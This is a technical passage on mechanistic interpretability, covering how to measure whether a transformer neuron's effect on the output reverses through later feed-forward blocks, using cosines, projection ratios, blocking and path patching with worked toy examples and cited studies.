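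In the version with an inhibited suppressor, the first two measurements give the same results, but the third has the opposite sign. The later unit adds $\max(0, 1 - x_2)\,(-1.5,0,0)$, so the neuron removes a negative output and the induced change is again (1.5, 0, 0). But the unit's read vector is now (0, −1, 0), and its cosine with the write vector is −0.89. The third measurement can therefore reveal a strong connection of either sign, but its sign alone doesn't show which way the neuron moves the output.

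Removing the rest of a block changes a real model far more than removing one neuron does, and it may give later layers inputs they rarely receive. Scaling the rest down by a few percent avoids this. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so the smaller change gives about the same answer if the later layers respond almost linearly.

### The original write can hide the response

At a later layer, the induced change is the neuron's original write plus all the responses to it so far. If most of the write is perpendicular to the readout direction, the cosine between the change and that direction stays small even after the responses have reversed the sign of the effect. Suppose the neuron writes (−0.5, 4, 0), and the later unit adds 0.375 times the second coordinate to the first. The direct and total effects are still −0.5 and +1.0, but the cosine only moves from −0.12 to +0.24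 because the 4 in the second coordinate dominates the vector's length. The later unit's induced output, measured separately, still has a cosine of +1.

An analyst can avoid this dilution by subtracting $a_i w_i$ from the induced change, which leaves only the responses, or by examining each block's induced output separately. Both can be computed from the same saved runs using the exact accounting of induced changes.

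Comparing whole states instead of changes makes the problem much worse, because a high similarity between whole states is weak evidence of what one neuron did. In the original example, the final state is (3, 1, 0) with the neuron and (2, 0, 0) without it. Their cosine is 0.95, mostly because both states contain everything else the model wrote.

A series of cosines taken at one position can miss much of what an early neuron does, because attention moves its effect to other positions. Oskin added a fixed direction to the residual stream at 10% of positions in a 12-layer model. The typical change at the other positions was 40% as large as at the modified ones when the direction was added at the first layer, and 4% as large when it was added at the last.

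### Choosing the read vector

The raw read vector $r_j$ does not account for the normalisation before neuron $j$'s block or, in a gated block, the gate. Oh and colleagues include both by using the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the residual stream, which they call the effective reader. Its dot product with the contribution $a_i w_i$ is the first-order change in neuron $j$'s activation. Normalisation cancels any change that only lengthens the state, so a write exactly along the current state produces almost no response in a later block, whatever its cosine with the raw read vectors.

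The choice of read vector can reverse the sign of the measurement. In the first block of OLMo-1B, a gated model, the dot product between a neuron's read vector and its own write vector was negative for about 0.5% of neurons using raw read vectors and about 99.5% using effective ones. The gates in that block were negative on most of the text, which flips the influence of the linear read vector. When the researchers left out positions with negative gates, the two versions agreed in sign for 90–92% of neurons in every gated model they tested. In their own ungated models, with 124 and 405 million parameters, the versions agreed for 96–99% of neurons without leaving out any positions. Weights alone are therefore a poor guide to whether an earlier write excites or inhibits a later neuron in a gated model.

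Oh and colleagues also tested how well the third measurement predicts later neurons' responses in the 405-million-parameter models. They computed how each later neuron would respond if it received only the original write through the residual stream. They then compared this with the change they measured when they scaled the earlier neuron's activation up and down by half.

At the next block, the predicted and actual responses had a cosine of 0.99. Four blocks on, the actual response still pointed in the predicted direction but was about 0.6 times as large as predicted, and after twelve blocks it was about a fifth as large. The ratio of actual to predicted response never became negative. In these models, later computation weakens the signal that a neuron sends to later neurons but does not usually reverse it. A reversal at the output would more likely come from what those later neurons write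 in response, which the second measurement covers.

The response was also spread over about 1,800 of the next block's 4,096 neurons. The later neuron whose read vector has the highest cosine with $w_i$ may therefore account for very little of the effect. The analyst needs to multiply each later neuron's response by that neuron's own effect on the readout, then sum over all of them.

### Comparing vectors in the same frame

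The write vector and the later read vectors belong to the same residual stream, so an analyst can compare them directly, without converting either to tokens. Converting them first can hide a connection, because early and middle layers represent tokens in different directions from the output matrix.

Oskin tested this on pairs of components in the middle of a model, where one writes what the other reads. Scoring the writer's tokens through the output matrix and the reader's through its own layer's average token states gave a correlation of −0.02, which suggests no connection. Scoring both through the reader's layer gave +0.28 for the same pairs and beat a random control of matching size 76% of the time. Oskin notes that a null result caused by scoring in the wrong frame looks exactly like a real one.

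The same mismatch also appears on the read side alone. Oskin substituted tokens into ordinary text to find the eight that most strongly activated each neuron, then tried to recover them from the neuron's read vector. Multiplying the read vector by the output matrix recovered 7% of them, compared with 1.6% by chance. Replacing the output matrix with the layer's average token states raised this to 58.9%. But the advantage disappeared further down the list, and by 256 tokens the read vector did worse than chance.

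These results show that a projection onto output tokens can miss a link between two middle layers. However, a correlation of +0.28 may be too weak to predict a neuron's response, and an average over many pairs doesn't identify which pairs have a strong link.

To compare components that are many layers apart, Oskin multiplied the earlier component's write vector by a linear map for each layer in between, fitted to predict the next layer's state from the current one. Each earlier component's weight was the cosine between the result and a later neuron's read vector. The weighted sum of the earlier components' activations gave a score for how strongly each token should drive the later neuron. A token that drove the neuron outscored one that didn't 63% of the time if the driving token belonged to a recognisable group, and 58% of the time otherwise, where chance is 50%. The scores were therefore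 a real but weak predictor in this model. Fitted maps also describe how whole states usually change, so they share the tuned lens's weakness when used for a single neuron.

### Erasure and the projection ratio

Later layers may remove what an earlier component wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components clear space in the stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) documents an example in a small model and describes erasure as three steps: a component writes to the stream, later components read what it wrote, and another component also reads it and writes its negative.

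They worked with GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream, and measured how much of each component's output remained at every layer. Their measure is the projection ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x\cdot b}{|b|^2},$$

where $b$ is the component's output and $x$ is the state of the stream. It is 1 when the stream contains all of $b$ and 0 when it contains none of it.

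On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for the output of one first-layer attention head stayed at about 1 through the first two layers, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they cancelled a median of 90.7% of the first head's output.

To check that the erasure depended on the first head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the values that those six heads read. This raised the ratio after the block from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that block depended on the six heads reading the first head's output. The ratio still fell at later layers, so other components were probably erasing the output too.

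Erasure makes a direct effect misleading. At every position in 30 samples, the researchers measured the logit difference between the model's top two tokens, and the six heads cancelled on average about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to it. The researchers also wrote four prompts whose natural next token aligned with the first head's output. One ended "either on the top or on the", with "bottom" as the answer. The head's direct contribution appeared to favour the right word, but it hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times per prompt, so the head couldn't have been using the prompt to choose the word. The same replacement strongly changed the contributions of four other heads with large direct effects.

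The writer and the erasers in this study are all attention heads in one small model. Feed-forward neurons can also act as erasers. A neuron with a positive activation whose write vector points against its read vector subtracts some of what activated it. Most neurons in Oh and colleagues' larger models had this form, and among the core neurons that did, 373 of 381 shortened the residual stream on average. In OLMo-1B, the figure was 162 of 243. Shortening the stream is consistent with erasure, but it doesn't show which earlier component's output the neuron removed.

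Erasure alone can't produce the reversal of an opposed neuron unless later layers remove more than the neuron wrote. If they write back a fraction $c$ of the neuron's output with the opposite sign, $(1-c)\,a_i w_i$ remains. The direct effect shrinks by the same fraction, reaches zero at $c = 1$ and changes sign only when $c > 1$. In GELU-4L, the combined output of the six heads cancelled more than 112.8% of the first head's output on a quarter of the samples. But that figure includes anything the six heads would have written regardless of the first head, so it doesn't show that the first head's effect changed sign.

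Partial erasure can still make a reversal easier. If later layers cancel most of a neuron's negative contribution after other neurons have responded to the rest of its output, a smaller positive response is enough to make the total positive.

The projection ratio doesn't distinguish partial erasure from reversal along the readout. In the three-coordinate example, the neuron's change after the later unit is (1, 1, 0), and its projection ratio on the original write (−0.5, 1, 0) is 0.4. That looks as if the later unit erased 60% of the write. In fact the second coordinate is intact and the effect on the logit difference has reversed. Dividing the two changes along the readout gives a clearer result:

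$$\frac{q\cdot \Delta_i x_\ell}{q\cdot a_i w_i} = \frac{1.0}{-0.5} = -2.$$

A value of 1 means later layers leave the direct push unchanged, 0 means they cancel it, and a negative value means they reverse it. The ratio is unstable when the direct push is close to zero, so it's best to report the numerator and denominator as well.

The cosine with the original write can be low even if later layers haven't erased the write, because a large perpendicular response lowers the cosine but leaves the projection ratio at 1. Oskin's finding that an early write keeps about a tenth of its direction at the readout uses a cosine, so it may mean that later responses add large perpendicular components without removing the write.

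Janiak and colleagues compared the head's output with the whole residual stream $x$, which includes whatever other components wrote in the same direction. For a single neuron, this background can be larger than the neuron's own contribution. Using the induced change $\Delta_i x_\ell$ in place of $x$ removes this background.

### Controls for a rising cosine

An increase in alignment may have nothing to do with the particular neuron. The simplest check is to replace the neuron's contribution with a random vector of the same length, rerun the later layers, and record the same cosines. Repeating this a hundred times gives a range to compare with the neuron's own cosines.

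A stricter control keeps the part of the contribution that opposes the rest of the block and randomises only the perpendicular part. All the controls then start with the same cosine and differ only in the content that later layers might read. In the three-coordinate example, this control would have little power because 39% of the possible perpendicular directions are close enough to the later unit's read vector to reverse the effect. In a 768-dimensional stream, where random overlaps are typically about 0.04, the later unit would add only 0.06 to the logit difference, far too little to offset −0.5.

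Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because later layers respond less to them than to the directions the model uses. Oskin wrote four kinds of direction into the stream at different depths: random directions, a layer's token directions, main directions of variation in the state, and readout directions. The random ones changed direction least at every depth. The write vectors of other neurons in the same block, scaled to the same length, are therefore a useful additional comparison. If most of them show the same rise, it isn't specific to the neuron being studied.

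The projection ratio should also be compared with the ratio for a random direction, since later blocks can cancel part of any change. For a small change in a random direction, a block's average response along that direction is the trace of its Jacobian divided by the number of dimensions. In Oh and colleagues' 405-million-parameter models, the corresponding average was negative, so a typical block partly cancelled a random change. A ratio somewhat below 1 is therefore normal, and concluding that erasure is targeted requires a ratio well below the random one.

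Shared directions are another source of false alignment. Suppose two changes each consist of one unit in a direction of their own and two units in a direction $m$ that later layers write in response to almost anything, with all three directions orthogonal. Their cosine is 0.8, even though they share only $m$. Removing $m$ from both reduces the cosine to zero. The analyst can estimate $m$ by averaging the change at that layer over many other neurons, using separate prompts, and report the cosine with and without it. The dot product with the readout should keep $m$, because the shared direction may affect the output.

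Read vectors can also share a direction. Oh and colleagues found that the dominant direction along which a block weakens its input lay very close to the average of the block's read vectors, with cosines of 0.89 to 1.00. About 60% of the weakening along this direction remained when they shuffled which write vector belonged to which read vector, so much of it doesn't depend on how individual neurons pair read and write vectors. A write vector that overlaps with this average will appear to align with most of the block's neurons.

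Searching many neurons for a rise in alignment can also turn one up by chance. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so if one in a thousand shows a large increase by chance, a search of the whole model will find about 37. The analyst should choose the neuron, the layer and the token pair on one set of prompts and report the cosines on another. The sign of a small effect is especially unreliable. In one of Oh and colleagues' models, 167 core neurons wrote against their read vectors yet raised the correct token's logit on average, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only 40 of them.

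Their main result on the pairing of read and write vectors, by contrast, replicated on eight separate sets of new text. In each of three models, the effect size stayed within 9–12% of its original value.

As with total effects, averaging cosines over prompts can hide a change of sign. Suppose the later unit responds to the neuron on half of the prompts and stays inactive on the rest. The cosine between the neuron's change and the block's is then +0.71 on one half and −0.45 on the other. The average of the cosines is +0.13, and the cosine of the average change is +0.24. Neither value matches the cosine on any single prompt, so reporting the spread is better.

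Each cosine should be reported with a size, because a cosine can rise while the effect stays the same. Suppose another unit erases the second coordinate of the three-coordinate model after the later unit has read it. The neuron's final change becomes (1, 0, 0), and its cosine with the block's change rises from +0.71 to +1.00, but the effect on the logit difference stays at +1.0.

### From alignment to a path

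The first two measurements compare runs with and without the neuron, so they describe changes that the neuron causes. If a later feed-forward block's output moves toward the target when the neuron is present, and control vectors of the same length don't have this effect, there is good reason to suspect that the neuron acts through that block. However, the neuron's signal may reach the block through attention or another feed-forward block, and a layer after the block may cancel what the block adds.

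A small extension of the three-coordinate model illustrates the second gap. The later unit adds (1.5, 0, 1) when the second coordinate is 1, and a final unit subtracts 1.5 times the third coordinate from the first.

| Point in the model | Change from the neuron | Cosine with the block's change | Along the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the neuron's block | (−0.5, 1, 0) | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| After the later unit | (1, 1, 1) | +0.58 | +1.0 |
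| After the final unit | (−0.5, 1, 1) | −0.33 | −0.5 |

The alignment rises sharply after the later unit, whose induced output favours the target. The final unit then cancels that output, so the neuron's total effect is −0.5, the same as if the later unit hadn't responded. An analyst who measured alignment only up to the middle row would report a reversal that does not appear in the output.

Alignment without an intervention on the earlier component is weaker evidence. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, a method for judging whether a model's answer is correct, compare what attention adds at one layer with a change in the feed-forward output at a later one. They compute that change by running the later block with and without its own layer's attention update,

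$$\Delta m_\ell = F_\ell(h + a_\ell) - F_\ell(h),$$

where $h$ is the incoming state, $a_\ell$ is that layer's attention update and $F_\ell$ is the feed-forward block. They then average both vectors over the tokens of the answer and take the cosine. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, correct answers had a higher average alignment than wrong ones.

The measure helps predict which answers are right, as intended. But Miao and colleagues never remove the earlier attention update, so the cosine doesn't show that this update caused the later change. Both layers could be responding to the same words in the prompt.

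A more causal approach is to alter one feature and record what happens at later layers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, did this with sparse autoencoder features in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, aiming to make the models follow a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. For each feature associated with this behaviour, the researchers added its vector to the residual stream and listed the five features whose activations rose most at each affected layer. The lists were highly consistent whether they used 200 examples or 10.

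Many of the features Zhang and colleagues started from had little effect on the answer. At two layers of Gemma-2-9B, steering some features individually worked better than steering all the selected features together. They suggest that an influential feature also activates others that merely accompany the behaviour. These accompanying features would respond to an earlier neuron without carrying any of its effect to the output. The lists also include only features that became more active, so they would miss an effect that works by making a suppressing feature less active.

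The third measurement has a related problem, because components that read similar inputs tend to be active together even if neither writes to the other. Oskin compared two ways of predicting which tokens drive a neuron. One weighted each earlier component by how well its write vector aligned with the neuron's read vector. The other used the similarity of their read vectors, which doesn't depend on any connection between them. In the main model the two methods ranked the tokens about equally well, so a good ranking did not show that the earlier components drove the neuron.

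When Oskin deleted 24 random earlier components at a time, the weights based on write vectors predicted which tokens would lose their effect on the neuron, but the weights based on similar read vectors did not. This test can't distinguish a direct link from one that passes through a third component. Telling them apart requires disabling one link at a time while the rest of the model runs normally.

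## Confirming which later feed-forward blocks carry the effect

To confirm that a later feed-forward block carries part of a neuron's effect to the output, an analyst has to intervene on both the neuron and the block. The analyst can cut off the route through that block and leave every other route open (blocking), or let the effect through that route alone and keep the rest of the model as it was (path patching).

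### Blocking one later block

1. Measure the neuron's total effect, $T$, and save the output of every later feed-forward block from the unaltered run.
2. Alter the neuron in the same way, but replace the output of block $\ell$ with the one saved in step 1. Everything after that block recomputes. Call the remaining effect $R_\ell$.
3. Subtract to get the blocked effect, $B_\ell = T - R_\ell$.

In the three-coordinate example, the total effect is +1.0 and the effect with the later unit held is −0.5. The blocked effect is therefore +1.5, which is the whole indirect effect. If an opposed neuron similarly raises the target when a later block is free and lowers it when that block is held, the reversal depends on that block.

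If the neuron sits before the prediction position, the analyst has to hold the block's output fixed at the neuron's position and every later one. Otherwise the signal can still pass through the block at a position where its output isn't fixed.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses this design on groups of layers. It copies the outputs of earlier attention layers between matched harmful and harmless prompts, then restores later feed-forward outputs to their unpatched values. In most configurations, this removed a substantial part of the effect on the model's tendency to refuse, but in one configuration of Qwen3.5-9B the two fractions removed were only 19% and 11%.

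Most later blocks respond slightly to almost any change, so the effect removed by blocking some of them should be compared with a control. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) ablates one attention head and holds fixed four later heads that path patching had linked to it. The mediated fraction is $1 - R/T$, where $T$ is the ablation's total effect on the model's predictive fit and $R$ is the effect that remains with the later heads held fixed. Among the galaxies most obscured by dust, holding the four heads fixed removed 3.0% of the effect, with a confidence interval from −0.6% to 6.4%. Doing the same with four control heads in the same blocks gave −4.1%. The four linked heads together carried almost none of the effect, even though the individual links had passed their own tests.

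A fraction of the total effect is a poor measure for an opposed neuron, because the total can be close to zero. If the direct effect is −0.50 and one block supplies an indirect effect of +0.55, the total is 0.05. Blocking the indirect effect then removes 0.55, or 1,100% of the total.

The routed sufficiency measure in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* avoids this problem. The study compares sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and measures the gap $G$ between the log-probabilities of the two verb forms. Let $G^b$ be the gap on the first sentence and $G^s$ the gap on the second, with the verb forms in the same order. A neuron's sufficiency is the share of the difference that appears when the neuron takes its value from the second sentence:

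$$\mathrm{Suff}(n) = \frac{G^b - G^{n \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}, \qquad \mathrm{RSuff}_{n\to h} = \mathrm{Suff}(n) - \mathrm{Suff}(n;\, h\ \text{held}).$$

The second quantity is the part of the neuron's sufficiency that disappears when the researchers hold head $h$ at its original value. The denominator is the effect of changing the whole sentence, so it doesn't shrink to zero when the neuron's own effect does. In Pythia-1B the average gaps were +3.48 and −3.48, a difference of 6.96, so a blocked effect of 0.55 would be 0.55 / 6.96, or about 8%.

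The measure needs two changes to suit feed-forward blocks. First, the study holds fixed only the connection from the neuron's position to the prediction position. A feed-forward block has no such connection, so the analyst has to hold its whole output fixed. Second, the study sets negative values to zero when it sorts neurons by route. The analyst should keep those values for an opposed neuron, because the test is meant to find their signs.

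### Path patching to one later block

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching in 2022 to trace how attention heads in GPT-2 small influence one another. Here we need a version that passes one neuron's change to a single later block.

1. Take the input to block $\ell$ from the unchanged run and add the neuron's changed contribution, $\Delta a_i\, w_i$.
2. Compute the block's output from that input, including its normalisation.
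3. Run the model with the neuron unchanged, and replace the output of block $\ell$ with the new one. Let the layers after it recompute.
4. Record the change in the logit difference, $P_\ell$.

In the three-coordinate example, the later unit receives a second coordinate of 1 and adds 1.5. The neuron's own −0.5 never enters the stream, so the logit difference rises from 2.0 to 3.5. $P$ is therefore +1.5, the same as the blocked effect.

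Everything between the neuron and the block has to stay at its original value. Some versions of path patching trace only attention heads and let the feed-forward blocks in between recompute. These versions would not separate the signal that reaches the receiving block directly from the neuron from signals that arrive through other feed-forward blocks. Also holding the layers after block $\ell$ fixed measures only the part of the block's response that goes straight to the readout.

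### When the two tests disagree

Suppose a neuron writes (0, 1, 0), so it has no direct effect, and two later blocks, B and C, are involved in an indirect effect of +1.5. The table shows three ways to connect B and C. The first is the earlier two-block chain, in which C reads only what B writes. In the other two, B and C each read the second coordinate and add 1 to the third, $x_3$, which a final unit D converts into the push.

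| Connection | Blocking B | Blocking C | Path patching to B | Path patching to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B feeds C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Either is enough: D adds 1.5 × min(1, $x_3$) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both are needed: D adds 1.5 × max(0, $x_3$ − 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, path patching to C gives zero because C doesn't read the neuron's output. Blocking C still removes the effect because the signal reaches C through B. The disagreements in the other rows come from an interaction in which B's contribution depends on whether C has also responded.

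A third run separates these two causes. It leaves the neuron unchanged and inserts the output that block $\ell$ had in the full altered run. Unlike the path-patched output, this includes the block's response to signals that came through other components. In the first row, inserting C's altered output gives 1.5, which agrees with blocking, so blocking and path patching differ there only because of how the signal reached C.

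What remains between blocking and insertion is interaction. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive it for changes to a model's input, and the same algebra applies when the change is to a neuron. Write $Y(n, m)$ for the logit difference, where $n$ is 1 if the neuron is altered and $m$ is 1 if the block has its altered output. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)}_{\text{blocking}} = \underbrace{Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)}_{\text{insertion}} + \text{interaction}.$$

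The interaction is zero if everything after the block is linear over the range of the change. Blocking and insertion must therefore agree exactly for the last feed-forward block when the final scale is fixed, so comparing them there is a useful test of the code.

For earlier blocks, the interaction depends on how much the alteration changes the block's output and everything that bypasses the block, and on how nonlinear the later computation is. Halving a small alteration halves both changes, so the interaction falls to about a quarter while the effects fall to about half. Repeating the tests with half the alteration therefore shows whether a disagreement comes from the interaction.

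Interactions between a component and the rest of the run can be large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied an attention head in GPT-2 small that copies the correct name to the output. Inserting its normal output into a run on a different prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing that output from the normal run lowered it by only 0.29. Across all heads, the rankings from the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed by one singular or plural word. On a task that changed the names in the prompt, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Changing one neuron is usually a smaller change than changing the prompt, so the two tests are more likely to agree. But an opposed neuron's total effect is a difference between larger numbers, so even a modest interaction can change its sign.

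### Why the shares need not add up

The blocked effects in the table sum to 3.0, 0 and 3.0, although the indirect effect is 1.5 each time. Blocking counts a serial route once for every block on it, and it misses a block whose work another block can do, as in self-repair. For two blocks held together,

$$B_{\{1,2\}} = B_1 + B_2 + \text{cross-interaction}.$$

Each group of two or more blocks has one interaction, so $n$ blocks have $2^n - n - 1$ interactions. Ten later blocks have 1,013.

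The sign of a component's effect can also depend on which other components are held fixed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in a known GPT-2 small circuit with outputs from another prompt, which lowered the logit difference in favor of the correct name by about 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit's outputs were replaced.

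Averaging each block's share over every order in which the blocks could be released makes the shares sum correctly. These averages are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result among its contributors. B and C would get 0.75 each in all three rows of the table, so the shares would no longer show whether the blocks work in series, duplicate each other or depend on each other.

A practical order is to hold all later feed-forward blocks fixed together, then each block alone, then pairs of blocks that mattered individually or might compensate for each other. If the single-block results don't sum to the joint result, the gap is a finding worth reporting.

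### Ruling out attention

The test for a neuron at the prediction position is to hold the complete output of every later attention block fixed and let only the feed-forward blocks respond. A second run holds the feed-forward blocks fixed and lets attention respond. Suppose the neuron's effect is −0.5 with both kinds of block fixed, +0.9 when only the feed-forward blocks respond, −0.4 when only attention responds, and +1.0 when both respond. Then the feed-forward blocks are enough to reverse the sign without attention, but attention is not enough without them. If the effect were instead −0.5 when either kind responded alone and +1.0 when both did, the reversal would need both.

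In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, restoring later feed-forward outputs removed more of the effect than restoring attention outputs at matched sites.

*Where Grokking Happens* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown, using a two-layer transformer small enough to cover every route. One pattern in the first attention block had an effect of 2.73 bits per example. The study attributed 2.63 bits to the final feed-forward block, 0.05 to the direct route, 0.03 to later attention and 0.02 to the first feed-forward block. The researchers had wrongly predicted that the first feed-forward block would matter. Their new hypothesis, that the final block carries most of the effect, came from these results, so they tested it on models trained from new random starting points. The final block carried 2.64 of 2.77 bits, and more than the other routes combined in all 12 models.

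Attention can also carry most of the effect. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines why wrong labels in a prompt's examples mislead Pythia-1B. Patching feed-forward outputs recovered 6.0% of the correct behaviour at layer 7 and −0.4% at layer 11, while patching attention outputs recovered far more. In path patching, only 1.6% of the effect passed from one important attention layer to another, so these layers appear to contribute in parallel.

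If the neuron is at an earlier position, its signal can reach the prediction only through attention. The analyst can then locate only the feed-forward steps before and after attention moves the signal, by holding a block fixed separately at the neuron's position and at the prediction position. This situation is common for early neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to *ADAG*, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

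### From blocks to individual neurons

Once a block passes these tests, the analyst can look for the neurons inside it that respond. Holding thousands of them one at a time is slow, so most studies rank them first. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, uses attribution patching to estimate what holding each later neuron would do. It takes the gradient in the altered run, because the neuron will be held in that state. This gradient only selects candidates. The evidence comes from an exact intervention on a different set of examples, which holds the top $k$ neurons together and compares the result with two random draws of $k$ neurons. Twelve neurons, six in each of two blocks, ranked in the top 20 for each of two kinds of comparison and made up the final set. The researchers then used the same 12 on prompts with three numbers.

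In the last block, individual neurons' shares of the effect sum to the block's share if the final scale is held fixed. In earlier blocks they may not, because later layers respond to the combined change.

The ranking should keep both large positive and large negative scores. *ADAG* notes that neurons driven by the same inputs often have opposing effects on the output. A test that holds only the neurons favouring the target will overstate what the block contributes.

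Two recent studies suggest that a search at this level is feasible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looks for small sets of neurons that can account for a behaviour, and scores each set $C$ with two measures. Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when every neuron outside $C$ is set to its mean, $m(\text{all})$ the value in the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the value with every neuron at its mean. Then

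$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Completeness uses the same formula but ablates $C$ and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. For singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores on 40 held-out pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types.

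*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* narrows the main route for verb agreement in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. Setting these to their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb, and giving them their values from the opposite sentence produced 83% of the switch. Doing the same to every component in the layers and positions studied gave 83% and 88%. Eight of the neurons come after the attention head, some of which oppose the correct verb.

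These scores apply to a set of neurons as a whole, so they don't show that one neuron in it acts through another. A weak opposed neuron could also be missing from the set without lowering them much. The choice of ranking matters most for weak neurons. When the syntactic-circuit researchers included routes through later feed-forward blocks in the scores they used to rank neurons, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did.

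Oskin tested a specific link by writing a signal into a model to drive a neuron two layers later, one the model had learned in training. Of the signal's effect, 86% passed through that neuron. This is strong evidence that an effect can follow a narrow path across layers, but weaker evidence of how often that happens, because Oskin designed the signal to drive that neuron. In the models that Oh and colleagues studied, an ordinary neuron's signal spread much more widely.

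### What transcoders add

When a response is spread over hundreds or thousands of neurons, a transcoder may give a shorter description. It is a separately trained network that takes a feed-forward block's input and predicts its output from a few active features:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, $d_k$ is the vector it writes, and $\varepsilon$ is what the transcoder fails to reproduce. Any constant term is omitted because it cancels between runs. Each feature has a read vector, so the analyst can compute its overlap with the earlier neuron's write vector, as with ordinary neurons. Ideally, a handful of features with recognisable meanings will replace hundreds of neurons that have no recognisable meaning.

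The transcoder's error matters more when explaining one neuron's effect than when describing the whole block. Suppose the block's output has length 100 and the error has length 10, and altering one neuron changes the output by a vector of length 2 and the error by a vector of length 1. The transcoder reproduces most of the block's output, but the change in its error is half as long as the change the analyst wants to explain. If the change in the error lies along the readout direction, the features may even give the wrong sign for the neuron's effect.

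The analyst should therefore report $q \cdot \Delta\varepsilon / \sigma$ beside the sum over features, and run every intervention in the original model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues for using neurons instead of learned features partly because of these error terms, and partly because learned features tend to split one concept among several features or absorb part of another feature.

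### Paths that cancel

A block can have a blocked effect near zero because it doesn't respond to the neuron, or because its positive and negative responses cancel. Liu and colleagues built a toy network that shows the second case. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and one intermediate unit, $c$, and computes $a + b - ab$. In part of the input range, the direct path from $a$ to the output is negative and the path through $c$ is positive by the same amount. Someone analyzing $a$ alone would conclude that it doesn't matter there.

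Their method gives each path its own contribution. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value, multiplies the derivatives along the path at each point, and integrates the product. For a path through units $A^0, A^1, \ldots, A^L$,

$$C = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{\partial A^0}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha,$$

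where $\alpha$ runs from the baseline at 0 to the input at 1. The contributions of all paths sum exactly to the change in the output. In a linear network they equal the results of path patching. In the toy network they equal the Shapley values, while path patching from the full model gives different numbers, because it tests each path in only one setting of the others.

The neuron described earlier had paths to the score for 3 that nearly cancelled, yet their positive and negative totals were about as large as those behind its strong positive effect on 9 and its strong negative effect on 8. Adding up the paths through each second-layer neuron hid much of this cancellation, which was visible only in the individual paths. Liu and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so their results don't show how much paths cancel in a language model.

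Oskin's counts suggest that the contributions driving a typical neuron also cancel heavily. About a dozen earlier components account for 90% of what drives the neuron if opposing contributions are allowed to cancel, but it takes many thousands if they are not.

For a single later block, the analyst can sum the positive and negative values of $q \cdot w_j\,\Delta a_j / \sigma$ separately over the block's neurons. A block with totals of +3.0 and −2.9 has the same net direct push as one with +0.1 and 0, but a small change of prompt could easily reverse the sign of the first block's net push. The analyst can then hold the positive group fixed in one run and the negative group in another to check whether both effects remain after later layers respond.

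### A patch can activate a dormant path

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch can produce the expected output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Their concern was subspace patching, which copies only one direction of an internal state from one run to another. A three-unit network is enough to show the problem. For an input $x$, its hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

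$$0\cdot H_1 + 2\cdot H_2 + 1\cdot H_3 = x.$$

In every ordinary run, the third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies but does not affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we copy the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output at $x = 5$, so the patch looks completely successful, although the third unit never changed. The output changed because the patch used the difference in the first unit between the two runs to make the second unit nonzero.

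Makelov and colleagues proposed testing a patching result by splitting the patched direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that affects their output, then patching the second part alone. If the effect shrinks a lot, they call the original result an illusion.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the test to the third unit, which is the right answer. The part of its direction that the weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects the third unit.

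That result depends on leaving the part at its reduced length. If the part is rescaled to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original implementation does, it gives the full output of 5. They expected rescaling to widen the gap, but in this network it closes the gap. The illusory direction then also gives 5, because the output weights read only one direction. Depending on the scaling, either the correct direction fails the test or the illusory one passes.

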